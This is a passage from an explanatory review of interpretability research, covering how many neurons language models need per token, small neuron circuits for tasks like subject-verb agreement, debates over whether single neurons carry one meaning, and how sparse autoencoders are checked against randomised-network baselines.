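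The same conversion applies to the ablation result, but the answer depends on the model's scaling curve. If doubling the training compute lowers the loss by 5%, a 2.9% rise in loss cancels a little over half a doubling. If a doubling lowers the loss by only 1%, the same rise cancels almost three doublings, which is like losing 86% of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied to Bushnaq that the conversion is difficult in practice because the right scaling curve is usually hard to find.

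An average loss also doesn't show which predictions got worse. If the average is 2 per token, a 2.9% rise could mean that the loss goes up by 0.058 on every token, or that it goes up by 5.8 on 1% of tokens, ruining those predictions, and stays the same on the rest. This matters if the rare tokens are the ones we care about. Commenting on the Goodfire results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. We may learn little about those from measurements on ordinary text.

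### The reply from 23 models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures all come from one model. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts and 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole of each MLP block. The study allowed loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share fell and the number rose in all four dense families.

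| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In each family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, which grew 100-fold in the Gemma models, for example. The larger of two mixture-of-experts models from the Granite family also needed more neurons, but mostly because it has more layers.

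According to the reply, the 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token whatever the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this expert intact. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, rather than 7.8%. A shared expert with 512 neurons would account for this, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The original figure is therefore too low because it omits the shared expert, but counting that whole expert gives a figure that is too high, because the model could do without some of its neurons.

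In mixture-of-experts models, neurons inside an expert seem unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when we measure them on the tokens the router sends to that expert. If an expert receives mostly medical text, its neurons will respond most strongly to medical words, almost regardless of what they compute. To test this, inneratom-ai took two such models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar vectors. The neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's, so much of the apparent selectivity in these two models comes from sorting the tokens into groups.

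This test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not apply to it. The post includes a request for Goodfire to send corrections, but Goodfire does not appear to have responded publicly as of early December 2026.

### A survey with a different test

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* separately checks these trends in 13 model sizes from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using accuracy on nine sets of test questions instead of loss. Its measure, critical sparsity, is the largest share of activations that one can remove while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy.

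The survey keeps a layer's strongest neurons until their absolute values add up to a chosen fraction p of the layer's total. For example, if four activations have sizes 5, 3, 1 and 1 and p is 0.8, it keeps the first two. The number kept varies by token, but a single huge activation can distort it. If one neuron has an activation of 1,000 and a thousand others have 0.5 each, a p of 0.6 keeps only the first. According to the survey, such outliers may explain some odd readings in the largest Gemma model.

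Critical sparsity rose from 50% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to 74% in the 27-billion-parameter one. Multiplying the remaining share by each model's neuron count gives about 89,000 neurons per token for the smaller model and 345,000 for the larger. This agrees with the reply that larger models have a smaller share of active neurons but a greater number of them.

The other families are less regular. Qwen2.5-7B needs about 207,000 neurons per token, while Qwen2.5-14B needs about 188,000 because it has narrower MLP blocks and more of its neurons can be removed. Further training can also change the number a lot. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B needs about 213,000 neurons, though it has the same architecture as the version that needs 345,000. The number usually rises with model size, but we can't predict it from size alone.

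How much can be removed also depends on which values are pruned. The survey found that 52% of the neurons' final activations in Llama 3.1 8B could be removed, but only 28% of the gate values that go into them. Critical sparsity also varied between tasks. In LLaDA-8B, which writes text by filling in a whole passage over several steps, it ranged from 51% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, to 83% on questions about physical common sense. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only 8 of 128 experts per token, activity within individual experts was also sparse.

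### Share or count

The share is the natural measure for someone who wants to make a model faster, because it determines how much of the work the model could skip. It also reflects specialisation, since a neuron that matters on 5% of tokens is more selective than one that matters on half of them. However, the share depends on which neurons are included in the total. Counting the 120 unused experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B makes its share 16 times smaller, although the same neurons are active.

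For a person trying to understand one prediction, the number of active neurons seems more relevant than their share. At one second per neuron, reading 14,000 neurons would take about four hours, and reading 286,000 would take more than three days. By this standard, the larger Gemma model is much harder to read, even though a smaller share of its neurons is active.

By this count, a description in terms of neurons is also about as long as a dense one. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token means about 4,600 per layer. Each MLP block writes a vector of 5,376 numbers to the residual stream. Listing the block's important neurons takes almost as many numbers for their activations, plus labels to identify the neurons. The list may still be easier to understand if each neuron has a stable meaning.

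Still, the difficulty is probably less than the count suggests, because a reader seldom needs to explain the whole prediction to within 2.9% and may be able to group neurons that do related things. The number of descriptions a reader has to learn depends instead on how many neurons the model has in total.

In *Do neurons specialize more as models grow larger?*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence for "Rosetta neurons", which activate similarly in independently trained models. Larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller percentage of all neurons. Rosetta neurons also become more selective as models grow, while the remaining neurons do not. An average over all neurons could therefore hide a growing group of selective ones.

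Neither the share nor the count shows that the active neurons mean anything. If each neuron in an untrained layer with random weights has a threshold two standard deviations above its average input, and the inputs are normally distributed, about 2.3% of the neurons will be active at any time. This is sparser than Nemotron-H, but nobody would expect those neurons to stand for concepts. Ablation is a stricter test, because neurons that pass it must affect the predictions. But a neuron can pass by affecting predictions on many unrelated inputs, without having a meaning that a person could state.

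### Small circuits for single tasks

All of these counts cover everything a model predicts about a token, but explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They used four simple sentence templates, some with a distracting noun, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must be "have", not "has". For each template, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 others.

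The score m is the difference between the model's logits for the right and wrong verb forms. A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues set all the other neurons to their average activations over a dataset and recalculate the score. They then compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit kept) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated)).

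Completeness uses the same formula, but with everything except the circuit kept. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. For example, suppose the full model gives "are" an advantage of 4 logits, and this advantage falls to zero when all the neurons are set to their averages. If the circuit alone gives an advantage of 3.6 and the rest of the model alone gives 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.1.

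Measuring only faithfulness could miss a backup mechanism. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right verb, either group alone has a faithfulness of 1. But removing one group changes nothing because the other takes over, so completeness is also 1. Testing on new sentences also matters because ranking neurons by their influence always produces some influential ones, even in a network with no tidy circuit.

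About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures. This is a tiny fraction of the possible total, since the model has 458,752 neurons and Arora and colleagues count each one separately at every position in the sentence.

### Why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs

The neurons in an MLP block are the entries of the vector that the final weight matrix maps to a shorter output. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the output's coordinates. Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the output coordinates instead of the neurons. Arora and colleagues say this poor baseline partly explains why many researchers had concluded that neurons were too dense for tracing circuits and that SAE features were much sparser.

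The earlier argument about privileged bases suggests why. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single neuron writes a fixed vector with 4,096 entries, nearly all of which will usually be nonzero. Representing that output takes one node if the nodes are neurons, but could take thousands if they are the output's coordinates.

Even with the right neurons, circuits built from SAE features were somewhat smaller than those built from neurons until Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the score. They had first used Integrated Gradients, which moves an activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the paired sentence and averages how strongly the score responds along the way. This method is slow, and its estimates can be noisy in deep networks.

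The replacement, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as if they were linear for the given input. In SiLU, for example, RelP holds the multiplying factor constant. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, to avoid counting their product twice. If the product is 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each number by its gradient gives each a contribution of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients reduces each contribution to 3, so the total matches the product, 6.

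These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, and the final tests use the original model. RelP helped neurons more than SAE features, which closed the gap between them. Unlike SAE features, neurons also need no second network and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found supporting results in two Gemma 2 models.

### How far the small circuits reach

The circuit's count of 200 neurons and the ablation count of more than 200,000, which the survey's critical sparsity implies for Llama 3.1 8B, measure very different things. The agreement test measures only whether the model gives one of two verb forms a higher probability, not whether it still predicts a verb at all. The average activations may already contain much of what the sentences have in common. The attention blocks also keep running when the nodes are MLP neurons, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

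A small set of neurons can still have too many connections for a person to follow one by one. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and pruned the connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

In their second study, the researchers asked a less artificial question: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? The tracing method selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron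 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

The 23 neurons give an easily understood explanation, but they are less than a tenth of the selected circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping the neurons automatically.

Other behaviours may be harder to trace to a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still understand a large circuit if they can understand its individual neurons.

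## Single neurons: do they carry one meaning?

A circuit of a few hundred neurons helps a reader only if each neuron's function can be described briefly. Interpretability researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one concept and polysemantic if it responds to more than one. For several years, most of them thought neurons were usually polysemantic. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic reopened the question.

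### The older case against neurons

Several early papers, from 2012 onwards, found neurons that closely matched recognisable concepts, as Tigges and colleagues recount. Doubts that each neuron carries one meaning came largely from studies of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that early interpretability researchers used as their standard test subject. One of its neurons responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a paper quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

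In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of these neurons so that later neurons could recover it. This circuit introduced the idea of superposition to the field. According to Cammarata, it was the only such circuit they ever saw.

Neurons in language models looked less interpretable in two 2023 results that Cammarata cites. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and the team tested whether these descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. By the team's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons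 were interpretable.

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock", and the field largely moved on from single neurons to learned dictionaries. The older view that single neurons often lack one clear meaning is still common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, and lists superposition as one cause.

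### Cammarata's rereading of the image network

Cammarata now believes that the field, including the *Zoom In* team, misread these examples, though the essay presents this as a working hypothesis. In this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it.

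The original mistake may have come from feature visualisation, a method that adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set has far more pictures of dogs and cats than of cars. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* explains that the adjustments therefore tend to drift towards fur and whiskers, whatever the neuron responds to. Cammarata's team kept the method close to how real photographs activate the network, and looked at which images suppressed each neuron.

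According to 雷峰网's description of the new interpretation, the "dog" neurons in the car circuit detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, including cars seen from the front. Cammarata also found no later neuron that recovers the car from this combination. The second point is stronger, because storing a car in a combination of neurons would be useless if nothing retrieved it.

Whether the V-shape explanation gives the neuron one meaning depends on what we accept as a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for concepts with no natural human description, as long as we can recognise the same information in different contexts. By that standard, the neuron has one meaning, even though few people would have named "sharp V that opens outwards" as a category before seeing the images that activate it most strongly.

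The retraining experiments are better evidence of how common polysemantic neurons are than the two examples. When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable. The changes included residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, according to DeepTech深科技. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

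If the old layer was hard to interpret simply because it had too few neurons, changing the architecture without adding neurons shouldn't have fixed the problem. A defender of superposition could answer that residual connections let the network represent the surplus features elsewhere. This would fit Linsefors's view that transformers compress features in the residual stream and not in their neurons. An image classifier also has far fewer things to represent than a language model, so it may have little need for superposition in any layer.

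Other studies of image networks found limits to interpreting single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers. The SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and revealed curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. In AlexNet, another early image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons were a worse basis for explanations than principal components, the directions of greatest variance. Neither study examined the improved architecture, so both are compatible with Cammarata's account of what went wrong in older networks. They suggest that whether neurons are legible depends on how a network is built.

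### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new responses during training, each related to an earlier one. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would find no connection.

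Superposition explains the same observation differently. If a network puts two features on one neuron because they rarely occur together, they needn't have anything else in common, so we can infer almost nothing about one from the other. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's responses are related, so a researcher who knows some of them might be able to guess the rest.

The two accounts should make different predictions when a network has too few neurons. 雷峰网 describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer had no residual connections that would let signals bypass it. The ten neurons were still interpretable but covered broader categories. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

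This is good evidence that networks can respond to a shortage of neurons by generalizing. But it is a weaker test of superposition than it seems, because the toy models predict superposition only for rarely active features, and curves appear in most photographs. A fairer test would shrink a layer that represents many rare features, such as the names of particular people.

Recursive generalization also risks explaining too much. 雷峰网 gives an example of a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. With that many steps, a researcher could connect almost any two objects. The idea is still testable, because if it is right, the intermediate responses should appear during training before the distant ones. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons that could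 be found, and saw their responses spread to related things. A convincing case would need to show that the links between a neuron's responses are closer than those between randomly chosen responses.

The contrast with superposition is also less sharp because superposition doesn't always predict arbitrary mixtures of features. In the toy models, features that occurred together could share a direction when the model had too few dimensions.

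### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A positive activation pushes the residual stream along the neuron's fixed output vector, w, and a negative one pushes it in the opposite direction, so it makes sense to describe the two poles separately.

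Counting each pole separately also makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would. A neuron whose positive pole responds to Colorado and whose negative pole responds to cooking instructions would count as two clean poles, although the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated things. If 90% of poles responded mainly to one thing, and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles.

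The percentage also depends on how weak an activation has to be before we ignore it. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Suppose its strongest activation is 10. If we count only activations above 5, we may see only texts about the Titanic. If we instead count the strongest 1% of its activations, we may include some as low as 1, because so few texts mention the ship, and then we also see texts about steam engines.

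Cammarata opposes a standard threshold for all neurons and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range. That seems reasonable for understanding a particular neuron, but it creates a problem for an audit, because someone who sets the threshold separately for each neuron can choose thresholds that make the results look better.

Even with a fixed threshold, two careful people may count a neuron's jobs differently. For example, one may count closely related idioms in two languages as one job and the other as two. Tools can also miscount. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations predicted that the next word would be "boat", but the tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata considers the exact figure unimportant and included it partly because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point. In sets examined more closely, about 97% of neurons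 were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted, but these sets were small.

| Study | Model | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A one-layer language model | Human rating out of 14 | Median neuron scored 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | Whether GPT-4's description predicted activations | About 1.7% of neurons passed |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Whether a pole had one main job | About 90% of poles |

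The studies in the table differ in their models, tools and standards for success, so DeepTech深科技 rightly warns against reading the table as a rise from 1.7% to 90%. Running the 2026 tools on the 2023 models would help show how much of the difference comes from better tools.

### Sorting a neuron's firings by circuit

Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. Tigges and colleagues argue that this puts too much weight on whether the texts look alike to a person. They instead studied what neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

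For a given firing, they trace the small subcircuit of earlier neurons that drove the activation and later neurons that used the output. They then work out what each subcircuit computes and group those with similar computations into modes. A mode can include texts on different subjects if the neuron has the same function in each, and similar texts can belong to different modes.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal importance than the rest. The others had only a few modes that mattered. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado, which accounted for most of its causal importance, and a rare mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", so this could be a case of recursive generalization.

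This method groups firings less subjectively than comparing texts by eye, but it still requires a decision about how similar two subcircuits have to be to go in the same group. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions.

*NeuronScope* (2026) gives some support to the idea that one description per neuron is often not enough. It uses several cooperating AI agents to separate the different patterns that activate a neuron. In three open language models, the resulting descriptions matched the neurons' activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. Separating the patterns would help less if most neurons responded to just one narrow thing. The improvement is still compatible with Cammarata's view if the patterns are related offshoots.

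### Can a description predict the neuron?

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and describe it in ordinary language. A plausible description can still be wrong, so they tested the descriptions by having a separate judge model use them on new text.

When the alternatives were random texts, the judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But random texts are easy to rule out. If the description is "mentions of Colorado", a search for the word would do nearly as well, and the test couldn't distinguish a Colorado neuron from one that fires on American states in general.

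DeepTech深科技 reports a better test, which uses near misses, on 200 randomly chosen neurons from Cammarata's research. For each neuron, agents wrote texts that should activate it and texts of similar meaning that shouldn't. The neurons activated strongly on 76% of the first kind and 11% of the second. With equal numbers of each, this amounts to about 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. However, the 76% covers only descriptions that the researchers could effectively evaluate, and hard-to-describe neurons may be overrepresented among the rest.

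The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced them with activations that the judge had predicted token by token from the description. The predicted activations lowered the loss 73% as much as the best possible replacement would. The result applies to strong activations, which are easier to describe and more important to the model.

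The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard with a description that missed a neuron's main trigger, but quite possible with one that missed all the others. "Responds to Colorado" could pass all these tests without mentioning tornadoes, because a rare trigger has little effect on the average. DeepTech深科技 also points out that successful predictions don't guarantee that a description covers all of a neuron's functions.

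### Reading what a neuron adds

Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap study what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They use a tool called the J-lens to interpret a neuron's vector w, and check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

The leading example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is clearly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John" to the output. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's effect is easy to state, though someone could reasonably object that "John" is a word and that the two Johns are different concepts.

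A neuron's vector w is fixed, so if it combined "John" with "copper", the neuron would add both whenever it fired with the same sign. Shone and Dunlap saw two unrelated concepts added at once in about 1% of cases or less, which suggests that few neurons work this way.

The toy models left open whether one neuron contributes unrelated concepts on different inputs. Part of the answer is that a larger activation makes the neuron's contribution larger without changing its direction, so this could happen in only two ways. The activation could switch sign, which is why positive and negative activations need separate descriptions, or later parts of the model could use the same vector differently in different contexts.

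Researchers at Anthropic still disagree about that second possibility. Turner and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that each neuron activation contributes to several features of a computation, in a way that depends on context. The disagreement may be partly about the unit of analysis. Someone who looks for words in a neuron's output might find only "John", while someone who traces the neuron's effects through a learned dictionary might find several features that use it.

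Shone and Dunlap also address the older objection that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. If this holds generally, a researcher can label a vector's meaning once and reuse the label, including for the many related neurons a model uses to recall a single fact.

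Practical tests also provide evidence, since wrong labels shouldn't be much use. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

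### Which texts the descriptions come from

A description based on a neuron's activations depends on the texts that researchers run through the model. In travel writing, nearly all of the Colorado neuron's strong activations might concern the state, but in weather reports its rare tornado mode might dominate. The two sets of texts would lead to sensible but conflicting descriptions. Shone and Dunlap list this dependence on the dataset among the original reasons for giving up on neurons.

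After the Goodfire papers appeared, testingthewaters asked which documents and prompts they had used, and proposed further tests on several kinds of text, including random phrases, malicious prompts, odd tokens that make models behave strangely, and system prompts, which set out how a model should act. testingthewaters also proposed a task in which the model must learn randomly generated rules from examples in the prompt, and suggested judging explanations of the model's behaviour by whether they are more informative than reading the prompt.

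There are two partial replies. Agents that write their own test texts can go beyond the original corpus, as Tigges and colleagues showed with their record activations. But an agent given the description "Colorado" will write about Colorado, so it is unlikely to find an unknown mode. Reading the output vector w is a better safeguard, because w is the same for every text. It shows what the neuron will add in an unfamiliar situation, but not whether the neuron will fire there.

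Weak activations raise a similar problem, since they contain most of the variety missing from strong ones. Tigges and colleagues answer that their ablations indicate a neuron has most of its influence when it fires strongly. This is a good reason to describe strong activations first, but it doesn't show that weak ones can be safely ignored when many neurons fire weakly together or when the behaviour of interest is rare.

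### How much an informal audit can support

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That is too harsh on the retraining and squeezing experiments, which intervened on real networks, but fairer to the 90% figure, which comes from preliminary audits with flexible thresholds. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test that figure.

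Such a study will need a baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A neuron with random weights will still activate most strongly on some texts, and a capable AI agent may well find something those texts have in common. A score of 90% for trained neurons would mean much less if agents also assigned one main job to 60% of random neurons than if they did so for 5%. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines in their study, the kind of control that Méloux and colleagues recommend.

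### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted by Newsroom America, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. This is consistent with the 90% figure, because researchers could know what each neuron does and still know little about how the neurons work together. For example, labeling one neuron "Texas" and another "capital city" wouldn't explain why the model answers "Austin" and not "Dallas".

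When Arora and colleagues at Transluce studied the Dallas question, they could interpret individual neurons, but the whole circuit was still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata expects the work to get easier as researchers understand more neurons, because each one provides evidence about the neurons connected to it. DeepTech深科技 reports that the team's agents have examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs, which trace how neurons influence one another on the way to an output. Whether this work can explain complex behaviour will depend as much on understanding the connections between neurons as on labelling individual neurons.

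## Learned sparse dictionaries: what they find and how they are checked

Between 2023 and late 2026, most researchers who wanted readable parts looked for them in the dictionaries of SAEs and not in neurons.

### How an SAE works

The model under study stays fixed while an SAE trains on its activation vectors. The SAE's encoder gives each dictionary entry a score for the input vector x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

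The function f sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining entries, each multiplied by its score:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In a typical case, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on vectors of 2,304 numbers from the language model Gemma-2-2B. At one setting, about 160 entries were active per token.

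In the original design, f is a ReLU and training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty on the scores. Each decoder direction has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every score and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

The L1 penalty makes scores too low. Suppose x lies along one entry's direction and has length 1. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE gives a score of 0.9 instead of the correct 1. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest scores, so the designer sets L0 directly. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each entry.

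A lower L0 gives shorter but less accurate descriptions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this for top-k SAEs on GPT-2. The SAEs explained 86.2% of the variance in the activation vectors with 32 active entries, 89.2% with 64, and 90.2% with 80.

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so researchers describe the entries afterwards from the texts that activate them, as they do for neurons.

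### The results of 2023 and 2024

Two groups brought SAEs to wide attention in 2023, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and one at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken. In small transformers, they found dictionary features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. The typical neuron in the model Anthropic studied, by contrast, made little sense to the group's raters.

In 2024, other teams showed that the method works on large models. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and many later studies used the collection.

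These results showed that SAEs yield many features that people can describe, even in very large models. It was less clear whether these were the features the models use.

### What a good fit can show

A top-k SAE with k set to 64 describes every vector with at most 64 entries, even if the vectors are pure noise. Its low L0 therefore follows from the choice of k and can't be evidence that the model's representation is sparse. Better evidence would be that a few entries reconstruct the model's vectors more accurately than they reconstruct vectors with no hidden structure.

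Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAE fits on small datasets with fits on Gaussian noise. For the same accuracy, SAEs needed far fewer active entries on artificial data built from sparse features than on noise with the same mean and variance. Word vectors, which represent English words as lists of numbers, also needed fewer active entries than their Gaussian control, but the difference was smaller. However, passing either the word vectors or the noise through an untrained two-layer network made them easier for SAEs to describe sparsely. A sparse fit can therefore come from a network's architecture without any learning.

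An SAE can reconstruct its inputs accurately without learning the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each vector. In the more realistic of two versions, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four SAE designs, all given the correct L0 and dictionary size, each explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all common.

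Some features are much more common than others, which helps reconcile the two figures. The most common 9% produce about 59% of all the activity, so an SAE that learns only those can approximate much of the data. The test is also hard because, by the rule of thumb from compressed sensing, 3,200 features with 20 active need roughly 20 × ln(160) ≈ 101 dimensions, and the vectors have 100. But too few dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because when all the features were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

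### SAEs on untrained transformers

The main experiment by Heap and colleagues asked whether SAE features score well only when the underlying model has learned something. They trained top-k SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
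- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input
- a trained model that received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 sampled features per SAE. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a text showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The noise version scored near chance, so the test could detect a complete absence of structure. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with a control in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer transformer.

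This is probably because a random transformer still gives the same token the same starting vector every time. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Such features are easy to describe, but they reflect the input text rather than learned computation.

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of a feature's activation across different tokens does separate trained models from randomised ones. This entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. It increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Trained models also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. SAEs may therefore still find something real in trained models, but the experiment shows that a high average description score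 is weak evidence that they do.

### The dead salmon argument

Méloux and colleagues argue that comparisons like this should be routine. They propose a simple significance test. A researcher runs the same method on the real network and on B randomised ones, and counts how many randomised networks score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can reach the usual 5% threshold without much compute.

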